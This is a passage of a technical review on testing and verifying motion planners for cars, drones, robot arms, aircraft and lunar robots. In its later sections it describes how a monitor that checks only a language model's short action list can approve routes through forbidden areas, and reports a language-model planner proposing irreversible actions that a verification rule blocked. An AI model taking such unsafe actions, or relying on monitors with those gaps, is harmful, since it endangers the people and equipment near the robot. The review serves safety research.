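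Because the system works from a recording, it cannot change the suspected rule and check whether the incident disappears. Engineers can only judge whether an explanation is plausible. The system's timeline also depends on software that picks out unusual signals, and Seegers and colleagues warn that it may not show a missing message or a wrong value within the normal range. A planner defect that produces a smooth, well-formed trajectory could easily leave no unusual signal.

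### Learned planners and the image regions they depend on

All these methods look for a condition, a setting or a line of code, but some newer planners are trained networks that turn camera images directly into a trajectory. Their behaviour depends on millions of learned numbers, and no single number has to correspond to a rule such as "wait for cyclists". Shaw and colleagues left these end-to-end systems out of their review because such systems function as black boxes.

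An engineer can still change the input. An attribution map estimates which parts of an image a decision depended on. In *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) made such maps for three learned planners that each use six cameras. Their method divides the images into small regions and looks for those that keep the trajectory nearly the same when the planner receives only them, but change it a lot when they are removed. This applies the replace-and-repeat idea to patches of the image instead of components.

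The researchers expected planners to be less reliable when they depended on too little of the scene. They measured how concentrated each map was overall, within each camera's view, and between cameras, and tested whether these three measures predicted bad plans in recorded drives.

The measures predicted bad plans modestly well. Given one plan that would hit something and one that would not, they ranked the first as riskier about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Rankings based on simple facts about the objects in view, such as how many there were, were right 55% to 64% of the time. The measures were worse at predicting the distance between the planned path and the human driver's path, with a correlation of about 0.30. When the researchers flagged the tenth of plans from new scenes that looked riskiest, they caught about 40% of the plans with the largest errors. About 60% of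 the flagged plans were false alarms, meaning they were not among the plans with the largest errors.

Not all of those errors are dangerous, because a safe plan can differ from what the human driver did. The collision measure tests for overlap only at the planned waypoints, so it can miss collisions between them. The planners never drove the car, so the study does not show whether they would have corrected a bad plan a moment later. Each map took three to 21 minutes to compute, which is far too long for a warning on the road.

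An attribution map shows where the planner's evidence was but not how the planner used it, so it does not identify a rule. If the map highlights the cyclist behind the delivery robot, the network might have treated the cyclist as a reason to wait or as a reason to hurry. If the map leaves the cyclist out, the planner probably ignored them, but the cause could be a lack of similar training examples, poor detection, or a learned habit of disregarding whatever is behind the robot. The three measures are even less detailed because they record only how concentrated the map is, not which objects it covers.

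### Sorting failures by scene

*CorrectAD* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that tries to repair learned planners without finding the decision rule responsible. The system gives a vision-language model (a model that interprets both images and text) the camera views and the planned path from a simulated collision. The model attributes the failure to the foreground, the background or the weather, and describes the cause in words. These three categories came from experts' descriptions of 27 failures. The system then generates video of similar scenes and retrains the planner on it.

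The retraining lowered the average collision rate of UniAD, one of the planners that Yang and colleagues also studied, from 0.31% to 0.19% on a public set of recorded drives. Ma and colleagues also report that CorrectAD corrected 62.5% of failures, but their own count does not support this. Over three rounds of retraining, failures fell from 22 to 14, a drop of 36%, and four of the last 14 were new. The third round began with 16 failures, of which 10, or 62.5%, remained, so the reported figure may be the share that was still failing.

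The categories describe the scene rather than the planner's decision. "Weather" could cover both a planner that failed to detect a car in the rain and one that detected it but left too little room. Such explanations can also be far from the planner's error. In one of the paper's examples, the experts' and the model's explanations both cited a slippery road, but no car drove the planned path, so none could have skidded. The test only compared the path with recorded objects.

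Retraining that removes a collision does not show which of the old learned values caused it either, because it changes many of them together. Repairing a single suspected rule does test whether that rule was responsible. In CorrectAD's case, retraining also introduced collisions that had not happened before.

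## Which tests expose planner defects before deployment?

Tools that trace a failure to its cause require a failure to analyze, which before deployment usually comes from simulation. The most productive tests search automatically for scenes in which the planner does something dangerous. The difficulties are creating the rare situation in which a faulty rule matters and deciding what the planner should have done in it.

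### How a search closes in on a crash

A search-based test varies a scene, scores how close each version came to harm, keeps the worst and repeats. Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2022), in *Driving Quality-Guided Fuzzing*, describe DriveFuzz, a tool that tests a complete driving system in this way:

1. It starts with a map, a starting point and a destination.
2. It adds a vehicle, a pedestrian or a slippery patch, and makes several versions of the scene by changing details such as positions, speeds and weather.
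3. It runs each version in a simulator. A run fails if the car hits something, breaks a traffic rule (by speeding, leaving its lane or running a red light) or stands still for more than 60 seconds without good reason.
4. If no run fails, it keeps the version with the lowest driving score, adds another object and goes back to step 2.

The score is

$$\text{score} = -\left(n + \frac{c}{d}\right)$$

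where $n$ counts the moments of harsh acceleration, braking or turning and of skidding, $d$ is the smallest distance to another road user, and $c$ sets how much that distance matters. Suppose $c$ is 1 and the cyclist passes the delivery robot 2 metres away, with no harsh driving. The score is −0.5. If the cyclist starts a second later and passes at half a metre, the score is −2, so the search continues from the second version. The robot never brakes for a cyclist its filter has deleted, so only the distance term guides the search.

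To avoid blaming the car for impossible situations, DriveFuzz stops objects from appearing suddenly and limits other vehicles to about 20 mph. The speed limit also excludes some real hazards, such as a fast motorcycle coming up from behind.

Kim, Jeon and colleagues tested Autoware and Behavior Agent, a simpler driving program that comes with the CARLA simulator. They found 30 new bugs in the two systems, 17 of them in the planners, and three more in the simulator. They identified the causes by manually replaying the recordings.

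Some of the planner bugs closely resemble the delivery robot's filter. To save computation, Behavior Agent checked only its own lane for obstacles, so it missed objects when changing lanes or turning at an intersection. Neither planner acted to avoid vehicles approaching from behind or from the side, even though Autoware's laser scanner had detected them. The researchers classed this as a missing feature. Another team might not count it as a defect, since the specification of Conrad and Schildbach's highway planner makes an exception for vehicles behind it.

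Another bug shows why a few hand-made tests are not enough. Autoware ignored the car's width and length when turning past an obstacle, but the bumper hit the obstacle only if the obstacle was 14.6 to 15.26 metres from the car's starting point. A tester who tried positions a metre apart would miss that 66-centimetre window about a third of the time.

### Getting to a rarely used rule

DriveFuzz measures only how the car moves, so its score does not show how close the planner came to making a different decision. PlanFuzz, which Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) describe in *Too Afraid to Drive*, measures this inside the planner's code.

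One of the defects it found was in Apollo 5.0. Before driving along a lane, Apollo checked whether the free width was at least 2.11 metres, the width of the car. It also kept 0.4 metres away from any stationary object, including objects outside the lane. On a lane 2.7 metres wide, two boxes just outside the lines therefore left a calculated width of 2.7 − 0.8 = 1.9 metres, so Apollo treated the empty lane as blocked and stopped permanently.

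Suppose one box touches the outside of the left line and a tester moves another towards the right line:

| Distance of the second box from the line | Calculated free width | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 40 cm | 2.30 m | Drive on |
| 30 cm | 2.20 m | Drive on |
| 20 cm | 2.10 m | Lane blocked |

The decision is the same in the first two rows, so a search that used only the decision could not rank the second above the first. PlanFuzz also uses the numbers that the code compares. The calculated width is closer to 2.11 metres in the second row, so the search keeps moving the box in that direction.

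PlanFuzz checks the planner's behavior against "planning invariants". Each one specifies a driving situation, limits on what the tester may add to it, and what the planner should still do. For example, if every added object is stationary and outside the lane, the car should keep driving. PlanFuzz gives the planner the objects' true positions, which rules out perception errors.

Wan, Shen and colleagues used PlanFuzz, a testing tool guided by the planner's code, to find nine faults in two versions of Apollo and one of Autoware. Seven could make the car stop permanently. In one, Apollo reached a stop sign, put a parked bicycle on its list of road users that had arrived first, and waited for it to leave. From a suitable starting scene, PlanFuzz took 46 seconds on average to find a fault again, compared with 208 seconds when it made random changes without guidance from the code. A general-purpose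 fuzzer found none of the faults in 24 hours.

PlanFuzz's invariants detect only excessive caution, so it would not report a planner that pulled out in front of a cyclist. Apollo would also pass the test with the boxes if an engineer cut its 0.4-metre buffer to almost nothing, although the car might then scrape real obstacles.

A new invariant could cover the cyclist, but the search might still struggle with the delivery robot. Once the cyclist has been deleted, moving it closer doesn't change any of the numbers in the robot's collision check. DriveFuzz's cruder measure, the distance between the robot and the cyclist in the simulator, would work better.

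### Could the planner have avoided the crash?

A search that rewards collisions will also find some that no planner could prevent. Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2020) separated these from planner defects in *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis*. They rewound each simulated collision by two seconds and reran it with up to 100 other combinations of planner settings. If none prevented the collision, they replaced the planner with a program trained to choose the action least likely to end in a crash. The simulator reran the other cars instead of replaying their old movements, so they could react to the new behaviour.

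The planner under test used a standard formula for following other vehicles and controlled only the car's speed. The researchers ran it 15,000 times in each of two intersection scenes, first among cars that all drove similarly and then among cars with 50 very different driving styles.

| Scene | Other cars | Collisions | Avoided with new settings | Avoided only by the safer program | Avoided by neither |
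|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oncoming car turns across | Similar | 100 | 52 | 20 | 28 |
| Oncoming car turns across | Varied | 153 | 75 | 63 | 15 |
| Car crosses from the side | Similar | 23 | 12 | 0 | 11 |
| Car crosses from the side | Varied | 235 | 102 | 53 | 80 |

Varied traffic exposed many more avoidable collisions, especially in the crossing scene. In some of the collisions that neither method prevented, another car left its course and drove straight at the tested one, so those collisions are weak evidence of a planner defect.

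The researchers traced one of the avoidable collisions to a rule that made the planner respond only to vehicles inside a fan-shaped area in front of the car. The angle of the fan varied. When a car ahead stopped suddenly while turning a corner, the tested car braked. But the fan had narrowed to its minimum of 30 degrees, so the tested car sped up again and hit the stopped one. A wider minimum would probably have prevented the collision, but the researchers warn that it could change the planner's behaviour in other situations.

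Collisions labeled "avoided by neither" may still have been avoidable. Another action might have worked, or the planner might have made its mistake more than two seconds before the crash. The third group is also ambiguous. The safer program could steer and the tested planner could not, so those collisions may reflect a missing ability rather than a wrong setting.

*Teach-to-Crash* (2026), which uses language models to generate collision scenarios, replaces the reruns with a simple rule. A collision counts as avoidable if, at some moment shortly before it, the car had at least 5 metres of space to the side or enough space ahead to stop. The required space ahead is

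$$d_{\text{stop}} = \frac{v^2}{2 \times 6.5} + 1.5$$

with speed $v$ in metres per second, or about 9.2 metres at 10 m/s. By this rule, about 40% of the collisions were avoidable when CARLA's built-in autopilot was driving, and 84% when a learned controller was. The rule is cheap to apply, but it does not check whether braking would have led to a collision from behind, as a rerun can.

### Near misses in drone tests

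Drone researchers also have difficulty deciding what counts as a failure. In the UAV Testing Competition, which began in 2024, entrants write programs that place box-shaped obstacles in the way of a simulated drone running PX4-Avoidance, an open-source obstacle-avoidance system. According to *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (2026), the obstacles must fit inside an area of 70 by 40 metres without overlapping. The organisers score each set of tests by how close the drone comes to the obstacles and how much the tests differ from each other. Without the second measure, an entrant could submit one awkward gap many times with tiny changes.

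*Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator* (2025), which describes one of the entries, sets the danger threshold at 1.5 metres from any obstacle. A planner can pass closer than that without making an error. If the only way through is a gap 2.5 metres wide, every route comes within 1.25 metres of a box.

One detailed simulation can take several minutes, so the same entry's program first runs each layout in a rougher simulator that uses the same planner and is about ten times faster. It uses the estimated clearance to look for promising layouts. This lets the search consider more layouts, but it could discard a dangerous one if the danger depends on something the rough simulator leaves out.

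### What coverage leaves out

Teams also need to know when they have tested enough. Coverage measures how much of a program the tests have exercised. Function coverage is the share of functions that ran, and decision coverage is the share of possible decision outcomes in the code that occurred.

Low coverage is a useful warning, as in the Apollo tests by Kim and colleagues, which missed more than a third of the decision outcomes measured. High coverage is much weaker evidence that a planner is safe, because tests can exercise every outcome of a faulty rule without revealing the fault. The delivery robot's filter runs in every planning cycle, and a single trip with one parked car in front and another behind exercises both of its outcomes, "keep" and "delete". The robot still arrives safely.

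Kim, Jeon and colleagues chose not to guide DriveFuzz by code coverage because a driving system repeats the same loops with different data. Coverage therefore soon stops rising, even though the tests have included few situations.

Code coverage is even less informative about a cost function, because the same code runs whatever the weights are. In *A Mutation-based Approach for Assessing Weight Coverage of a Path Planner*, Laurent, Ishikawa and colleagues (2019) proposed counting a weight as covered if changing it alters the planned path in at least one test. They tried this on an industrial partner's planner with six weights, multiplying each in turn by 0, 0.5, 0.9, 1.1, 1.5, 2 and 10. This gave 42 altered planners, which they ran through ten scenarios.

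The tests covered all six weights, but the penalties for breaking the speed limit and for sharp curves each affected the path in only one scenario. The speed-limit penalty did so only when the researchers set it to zero. Neither penalty changed how close the car came to other objects.

The scenarios differed in how many weights they covered. Overtaking a parked car on an empty road covered two. Adding an oncoming car that was still far enough away to allow overtaking raised this to four. Driving straight ahead while a car passed in the opposite lane covered none, so the researchers suggest dropping that test.

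Small errors in the weights were hard to detect. Across the ten tests, halving a weight changed the car's path for only three of the six weights, and raising or lowering it by 10% did so for only one.

A test that covers a weight shows that the weight can affect a decision, but not that its value is right. Someone still has to judge the resulting path, and Laurent and colleagues point out that whether a crash occurs is a poor basis for that judgment.

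### Predicting how the plan should change

Metamorphic testing does not require the tester to know the correct path or speed. The tester runs a scene, changes it in a known way, runs it again and checks whether the output changed as it should. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025), for example, includes the rule that adding a pedestrian in front of the car should reduce its speed.

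The delivery robot could be tested in two runs, one with the van and no cyclist, and one with a cyclist who will reach the van at the same time as the robot. The robot should pull out in the first run and wait in the second. Because of the filter, it pulls out in both, which exposes the defect even if the cyclist swerves and nobody gets hurt.

The choice of relation matters a great deal. *Decictor* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested whether Apollo keeps to the best path when something irrelevant changes. It started with scenes in which a person had confirmed that the path was the best one, then added or moved traffic cones and vehicles where they should not affect it. A test failed if Apollo still completed the trip but took a clearly different route. The method found an average of 63.9 such scenes, compared with 35.4 for the best of the existing methods tested.

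These results show that harmless objects can distort Apollo's choices. But the delivery robot would do well on the same kind of test, because its planner deletes objects behind the robot, so adding harmless ones there doesn't change the plan. Only a test relation that requires the plan to change would catch this defect.

A relation can also be wrong. One relation in the 2025 driving study is that a car steering around an obstacle should steer the same way when testers add other road users. This holds only if the added road users stay out of the car's path. If one of them is a cyclist in the space the car is about to enter, steering the same way is dangerous.

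Researchers have also applied the idea to other robots. Adigun (2022), in *Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations*, used one relation for a single drone and one for several, and found weaknesses in the avoidance algorithm. *Detecting Non-Optimal Decisions of Embodied Agents via Diversity-Guided Metamorphic Testing* (2025) describes a check for robots that plan a series of actions. If a plan has 20 steps, the tester replaces step 4 with an irrelevant action, such as raising an arm, and has the robot replan the rest. If the robot now finishes in fewer than 20 steps, the original plan was not the best one. This check finds wasteful plans, which are not always dangerous.

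*MarMot* (2023), a paper on using metamorphic relations to monitor driving systems, notes that a planner can satisfy every relation and still be unsafe. A robot that slows down for a pedestrian passes a test that checks only whether it slows, even if it slows too little to stop.

### Why the same test can pass and then fail

Comparing two runs works only if the difference between them comes from the change the tester made, and in a full simulation it may not. *DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a scene in which Apollo passes a stationary vehicle and approaches a car waiting at a red light. In 16 of 20 runs of this scene, Apollo stopped well behind the waiting car. In others, it pulled up alongside the car, then turned left into it from a lane meant for going straight.

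Each run used the same software and scene, but the timing of messages varied. Apollo's components run separately and exchange messages, and the planner starts each cycle with the latest message from each of the others. If a message about the car's position arrives a few milliseconds late, the planner uses the previous one and may produce a slightly different path. That path changes what happens next, so the runs diverge.

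The planner itself gives the same output whenever it gets the same inputs in the same order. DeFT, the researchers' tool, uses this to turn one full simulation into a series of planner-only tests:

1. It records the messages that the components exchange during the simulation.
2. For each path the planner produced, it estimates when the planner collected its inputs. This must have been after the message that triggered the cycle and before the path appeared.
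3. It selects the messages the planner probably used, favouring recent ones and never going back to an older message than in the previous cycle.
4. It runs the planner alone on these inputs, in the original order, because the planner carries some information over from one cycle to the next.
5. It compares each new path with the original and keeps the inputs that reproduce it closely enough.

Making the planner save its own inputs would be simpler. When the researchers tried this, it added about 50 milliseconds to a cycle that normally took 220, and that delay could change how the car drives.

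The researchers tested DeFT on 6,158 Apollo scenarios from eight test generators, including DriveFuzz. In 658 of these scenarios, the first run ended in a collision, so they repeated those tests nine times.

| Measure | Full simulation | Planner-only tests |
|---|---|---|
| Paths reproduced exactly (of 231,463) | 1,116 on average | 224,888 |
| Failures reproduced in each repeat (of 658) | 564 to 598 | 658 |
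| Failures reproduced in all nine repeats | 471 | 658 |
| Average time to reproduce a failure, depending on the generator | 57 to 334 seconds | 15 to 79 seconds |

In the right-hand column, "reproduced" means that the planner again produced a path close to the one that had led to the collision. No car drives the path, so no collision occurs. In a smaller test with Autoware, DeFT also reproduced most paths exactly, although many of those scenes involved little more than driving straight.

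DeFT counts a test as passed when a fix makes the old path disappear. The new path could be dangerous too, so an engineer still needs to check it for collisions. DeFT also attributes a collision to the planner whenever the planned path leads to the point of impact, even though the planner may have responded sensibly to a wrong prediction.

### When another module changes

Regression testing means repeating old tests after a change to check that nothing has stopped working. Planner-only tests suit this well because if the same inputs produce a different path, the planner must have changed. Huai and colleagues suggest this use but did not measure how many new bugs the tests would catch.

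Planner-only tests use fixed inputs, so they can miss faults triggered by changes outside the planner. In Waymo's school-bus fault, a new prediction method activated an old priority in the planner. A planner-only test recorded before that release would contain the old predictions, so the planner would keep waiting for the bus and the test would pass.

An engineer could expose such a fault by replaying more of the system. The old and new prediction software would each process the same recording of a car waiting beside a bus, and the same planner would plan from each set of predictions. If the planner chose to wait with the old predictions and drive on with the new ones, the predictions must be the cause. A rule such as "stay stopped while the bus's signals are active" would identify driving on as the wrong decision. The comparison is valid only until the decisions first differ, because after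 that the car would be somewhere else and the rest of the recording would no longer fit. A full simulation could continue from there.

Old recordings also cannot test behavior that is new to the robot. When the programmer first let the delivery robot leave its lane, every existing test kept it in the lane, so the filter would have passed them all.

Testers could look for such defects without waiting for new prediction software. They could alter the predictions directly, much as PlanFuzz moves boxes, and search for a forecast that makes the planner drive past the bus. This might have revealed the bad priority before any release activated it. But such a search also produces forecasts the real software would never make, so engineers have to decide which failures matter, and before August 2025 they could reasonably have dismissed this one.

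## What can proofs and runtime checks guarantee?

A test shows what a planner did in the situations someone tried. A proof covers every situation that a mathematical model allows, including those nobody thought of, but not situations outside the model. A runtime check examines the plan the robot is about to carry out, using the information available at that moment.

Many proofs about planners go step by step. An engineer shows that a property holds at the start and that no permitted step can make it false, so it holds however long the robot drives. Suppose the property is that the delivery robot never pulls out within two seconds of a moving object. If the model includes cyclists approaching from behind, the proof fails and a model checker produces a counterexample, a concrete run that breaks the property. If the model includes only traffic ahead, the proof succeeds even though the faulty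 filter is still in the program.

### A highway planner at Bosch and Cariad

König, Heinzemann and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving*, applied model checking to a highway planner that Bosch, a car-parts maker, and Cariad, Volkswagen's software company, were developing. To check how the planner decides whether to move into the faster lane, their tool translated more than 1,000 lines of its code into a form that a model checker can search. The tool worked directly from the code, so the team could rerun it whenever the code changed.

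The team combined the planner with a model of traffic on three straight lanes. Every second, each other car could choose a new acceleration between −8 and 6 m/s², and could start or abandon a lane change. The other cars could drive rudely, but the planner's car could always avoid a crash by staying in its lane and immediately braking at up to 8 m/s². The planner received perfect information about the cars around it.

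The main property was that the car never touches a car in front of it. The model checker found two ways to break it:

- **A hidden lead car.** The planner tracked only the nearest car ahead and behind in each lane. In the counterexample, the car ahead speeds up and starts to leave the lane while another car, farther ahead, brakes hard. The planner takes the road to be clearing, accelerates, and hits the braking car one step later.
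- **A double merge.** The planner decides to move into the middle lane, waits two seconds and then moves. It watches only the neighbouring lane, so it misses a car that is entering the middle lane from the far side.

To fully repair the first defect, the planner has to keep enough distance for the worst case. Tracking a second car ahead would not be enough. As König and colleagues point out, however many cars the planner tracks, they could all leave the lane and reveal a stationary one beyond them. The double merge is easier to repair, for example by letting the planner cancel a lane change more flexibly.

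The tool turned each counterexample into pictures for the developers and a scenario for a simulator. The team replayed both scenarios with the full driving software and confirmed the crashes. The replay matters because a simplified model can produce crashes that the real software would avoid. The tool could not yet identify the lines of code involved. The researchers say that ordinary testing could also have found both defects, but with considerably more effort.

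They ran two kinds of search. A bounded search looks only for counterexamples, while an unbounded one can also prove that none exists.

| Other cars | Bounded search | Unbounded search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to about 1 minute | 30 seconds |
| 2 | Up to about 1 minute | 1 to 7 hours |
| 3 | Up to about 2 minutes | 16.6 hours |
| 4 | Up to about 2 minutes | 5.7 days (one run) |
| 10 | 19.6 minutes | No result given |

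The team considered two minutes acceptable for a check on every code change and several days for a check before a release. The averages leave out runs that never finished, some of which had gone on for weeks. All the runs in the table used the real planner and should have ended in a counterexample, so they do not show how long a proof would take. The team proved the property after repairing both defects, but only for a mock planner of about 100 lines.

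If the traffic model is gentler than real traffic, it may produce a false proof, and the error would not be visible in the result. The team therefore tried to make the model harsher than real traffic. This may produce false counterexamples, but a simulator can weed them out. The team did not establish how far a proof would hold on real roads.

The model also advances time in one-second steps. Two cars that approach each other at 15 metres per second get 15 metres closer in each step, so checking for contact only at each step could miss a collision, as the drone's planner missed the pole. The property also covers only cars in front, so a planner with the delivery robot's filter could satisfy it and still pull out in front of a faster vehicle and be hit from behind.

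### Certifying the whole motion of a robot arm

Robot arms usually rely on sampled collision checks too. *Certifying Bimanual RRT Motion Plans in a Second* (Amice, Werner and Tedrake, 2023) describes a method that checks the whole motion. If it reports a plan as safe, the plan has no collisions under the method's geometric model.

The method uses a fact about convex shapes, which have no dents or holes: two of them are apart exactly when a flat plane fits between them. The software divides the robot and the obstacles into convex parts. For each pair that could collide, it looks for a plane that separates them throughout the motion. The plane can move and tilt. For a robot part $A$ and an obstacle $B$, it must satisfy

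$$a(t)^{\top}x + b(t) > 0 \ \text{ for all } x \in A(t), \qquad a(t)^{\top}x + b(t) < 0 \ \text{ for all } x \in B(t)$$

at every time $t$ from 0 (the start) to 1 (the end).

There are infinitely many such times, so the software cannot test them one by one. Instead, it describes each joint angle $\theta$ by $\tan(\theta/2)$, which turns the sines and cosines in the robot's geometry into ratios of polynomials. The question is then whether certain polynomials stay at or above zero between 0 and 1. An optimiser tries to write each polynomial (here, one of even degree) as

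$$p(t) = \lambda(t) + t(1-t)\,\nu(t)$$

where $\lambda$ and $\nu$ are sums of squares. Squares are never negative, and neither is $t(1-t)$ in this range, so a polynomial in this form cannot fall below zero. The formula serves as a certificate that anyone can check.

In a constructed example, the clearance of one plan is $(t-0.25)^2 + 0.01$ metres, and the clearance of another is $(t-0.25)^2 - 0.01$ metres.

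| Time | First plan | Second plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.25 cm | 5.25 cm |
| 0.25 | 1 cm | −1 cm |
| 0.5 | 7.25 cm | 5.25 cm |
| 1 | 57.25 cm | 55.25 cm |

Both plans pass a check that samples clearance only at the start, middle and end. The first plan's clearance formula is a square plus a positive number, so the formula itself certifies that clearance is always positive. No such certificate exists for the second plan, because its clearance falls below zero between the sampled points.

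In the main test, two arms with a total of 12 joints reached into a shelf. The planner built a tree of 105 short motions. The software checked 246 pairs of shapes for each motion and certified 31 motions as collision-free. The researchers then tested 100,000 positions along each of the other 74 and found collisions in 72. The method cannot approve a plan that collides, but it can reject a safe one, as it probably did with the remaining two motions.

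Certifying the final plan took 1.2 seconds, and certifying the whole tree took 31.5 seconds. An ordinary check of one position takes microseconds. Amice and colleagues say their method is too slow to replace sampling inside a planner, which may check thousands of motions before it finds a route. A planner could still sample while it searches and certify only the final plan.

The guarantee holds only if the software has the shape and position of every obstacle and the arm follows the plan exactly. It would not cover a box left on the shelf since the last scan, or the steering errors that pushed Shi's simulated cars into obstacles. The planner must also express its plans in the new variables, which distort movements near a half turn of a joint.

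Other methods give up precision for speed. *Rectangular Pyramid Partitioning using Integrated Depth Sensors (RAPPIDS)* (Bucki, Lee and Mueller, 2020) encloses a drone in a sphere and divides the space that its depth camera shows to be empty into pyramids. A trajectory passes if it stays inside the pyramids. The method treats space hidden behind obstacles, and nearly everything outside the camera's view, as occupied. It checks thousands of trajectories in milliseconds, but it rejects some safe ones because the sphere is larger than the drone. It also works from a single image, so it does not account for objects that move into the empty space afterwards. The newer ColNav checker uses growing margins to allow for such movement.

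### Bad advice in an aircraft's table

ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration developed, tells an airline pilot to climb, descend or stay within a vertical speed limit when another aircraft comes too close. It chooses its advice from a huge table of scores that an optimisation program calculated in advance. Nobody wrote the entries by hand, so there is no list of rules to read.

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, checked a version of this table during development:

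1. For each instruction, they worked out a "safe region", a set of positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows the instruction will avoid the other aircraft. Avoiding it means never being within 500 feet (152 metres) horizontally and 100 feet (30 metres) vertically at the same time.
2. They proved, with theorem-proving software, that the aircraft stay apart if the system gives each instruction only inside its safe region.
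3. They compared the regions with the table's advice at all 648,591,384,375 of its points.

If pilots took three seconds to react, the table's advice fell outside its safe region at about 15 billion points (2.3%), even though another instruction would have been provably safe. The other 97.7% were "safe or unresolvable", where "unresolvable" means that no instruction passes the test, so this figure is not the share of safe advice.

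In one counterexample, the aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute while an intruder 1,200 feet above it descends at the same rate. The horizontal gap between them is 4,000 feet and shrinks at 180 feet per second, so it closes in about 22 seconds. The table's advice is "do not climb". The heights below are calculated from these figures and measured from the aircraft's starting height.

| When they meet | Pilot keeps climbing | Pilot levels off at once |
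|---|---|---|
| Aircraft's height | 1,111 feet | 155 feet |
| Intruder's height | 89 feet | 89 feet |
| Vertical separation | 1,022 feet | 66 feet |

Following the advice creates the danger, because the pilot would otherwise have passed well above the intruder. The proof led the researchers to a particular entry in the table, and they found that a major cause was an inaccurate estimate of when the two aircraft would meet. The developers therefore began improving the timing estimates.

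Many of the 15 billion counterexamples are less serious. ACAS X can change its advice every second, but the analysis rejected any instruction that was not safe to follow indefinitely. When the team later allowed for a follow-up instruction, the count fell from billions to hundreds of millions or fewer, depending on how they assumed pilots would react.

The 2015 analysis assumed that the intruder flies straight at a constant speed, that the pilot does not turn, and that the system knows both positions exactly. It also checked only the table's own points. Between them, ACAS X blends the neighbouring scores, and Jeannin and colleagues warn that this can produce advice that none of the neighbouring points gives. Suppose the highest score wins:

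| | Climb | Descend | Stay level |
|---|---|---|---|
| First point | **10** | 0 | 6 |
| Halfway | 5 | 5 | **6** |
| Second point | 0 | **10** | 6 |

A check of the two points would never examine "stay level", which is the advice halfway between them.

Later work has relaxed some of these limits and reduced the labour. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) treats the encounter as a game, which loosens the restrictions on how the intruder flies. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) reports that the original proof took hundreds of hours of human work and describes a way to generate such regions automatically. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) reworks the safety proof so that the version that is simpler to prove easily yields the version engineers can compare with the table.

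### Hidden waypoints in a language model's plan

When a language model plans for a robot, it often writes a short list of actions such as "go to the laboratory", and other software chooses the route. A safety monitor that checks only the list can approve a plan whose route crosses a forbidden construction area.

*GARV* (Das, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that expands each action into the places the robot would pass through. It needs a map of connected regions and an "action contract", which lists the routes that the navigation software may take for each action. The checker applies the safety rule to each region along every permitted route. It certifies the plan if all the routes obey the rule, and otherwise returns a route that breaks it as a counterexample.

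In October 2026, the researchers reported a test that used 28 prepared plans and no language model. The monitor approved the short list for 12 plans but rejected those plans after the checker added the hidden waypoints. All 14 safe plans still passed, and the monitor rejected the two openly unsafe plans from the short list alone. The researchers built hidden hazards into the 12 plans deliberately, so the result does not show how often such hazards occur.

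A separate test of 14 cases used a language-model planner called SPINE with a monitor called RoboGuard. Two plans had hidden hazards, two were openly unsafe and five were safe. The other five received no verdict because SPINE and RoboGuard used different formats for the "inspect" action. In a working robot, the response to such an error would matter as much as the check itself.

Checking only the expected route isn't always enough. In one of the team's cases, two routes to the goal were equally short, but only one was safe. The navigation software usually chose the safe one, but the plan could not be certified because the contract permitted both. The checker can also suggest a safe route, but the suggestion protects the robot only if the navigation software has to follow it.

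Das and colleagues note that a missing connection, an out-of-date map or a wrong description of how the software picks routes can invalidate a certificate. All their tests used fixed maps, and none involved a moving robot.

### Verify before doing what cannot be undone

A robot maintaining a base on the Moon may have to work with an unreliable planner and an inaccurate inventory. In *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) propose that the robot may act on an assumption if the action is reversible, such as looking for a spare part where the inventory lists it. Before an irreversible action, it must verify every listed precondition by measurement. For example, removing a module from a live power unit is irreversible because it permanently damages the connector.

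The researchers proved that under this rule the robot never takes an irreversible action with a false precondition, whatever the planner proposes and however wrong the inventory is. The proof has three conditions:

- The facts that engineers mark as trusted at the start are true.
- Actions change only what their descriptions list, and nothing else changes between the last equipment reading and the action.
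- Every measurement that gives a definite answer is correct.

Their November 2026 study tested the rule in simulation. A "hazardous action" was an irreversible one with at least one false precondition.

| Wrong observations | Trials | Trials with a hazardous action |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21,000 | 0 |
| 0.1% to 2% | 5,000 | 0 |
| 5% | 1,000 | 2 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 4 |

In the 21,000 trials, the researchers varied either the planner's faults or the errors in the inventory, up to making every entry false. A looser rule, which allows any action whose preconditions are not known to be false, led to a hazardous action in about 7% of the same trials.

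These trials used a conventional search planner, while the language model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash planned in 58 runs of a more detailed simulator. It proposed an irreversible action with an unverified precondition 19 times, and the researchers inserted four more such proposals. The rule blocked all 23, and no run contained a hazardous action. Under the looser rule, the robot carried out all 21 such proposals in 36 runs, and eight were hazardous. In six of the eight, the robot tried to hand over cargo at a place that was already occupied.

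The table does not establish that error rates up to 2% are safe. With 1,000 trials at each error rate, finding no hazardous action is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 hazardous actions per 1,000 trials. In the detailed simulator, 0.72% of sensed values were wrong overall, but the reading of whether the gripper held something was wrong 3 times out of 64, or about 4.7%. The trials with wrong observations also had a faultless planner and a correct inventory, so the study did not test observation, planner and inventory errors together. The observation errors were independent, and a shadow that made several readings wrong in the same way could be more dangerous than the same number of scattered errors.

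The definition of a hazard is also narrow. In five of the 58 runs, an item came to rest where the robot could not pick it up and the planner gave up, but none of these runs counted as hazardous.

### When the monitor shares the planner's mistake

Many designs for self-driving cars pair a planner with a monitor that can reject its output, according to Čaušević, a researcher at Mälardalen University in Sweden. How much protection the monitor adds depends on what it shares with the planner.

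| Shared with the planner | Mistake that both make |
|---|---|
| List of objects | The delivery robot's filter has deleted the cyclist |
| Prediction | The cyclist will turn off before the van |
| Map | The warehouse zone contains only robots |
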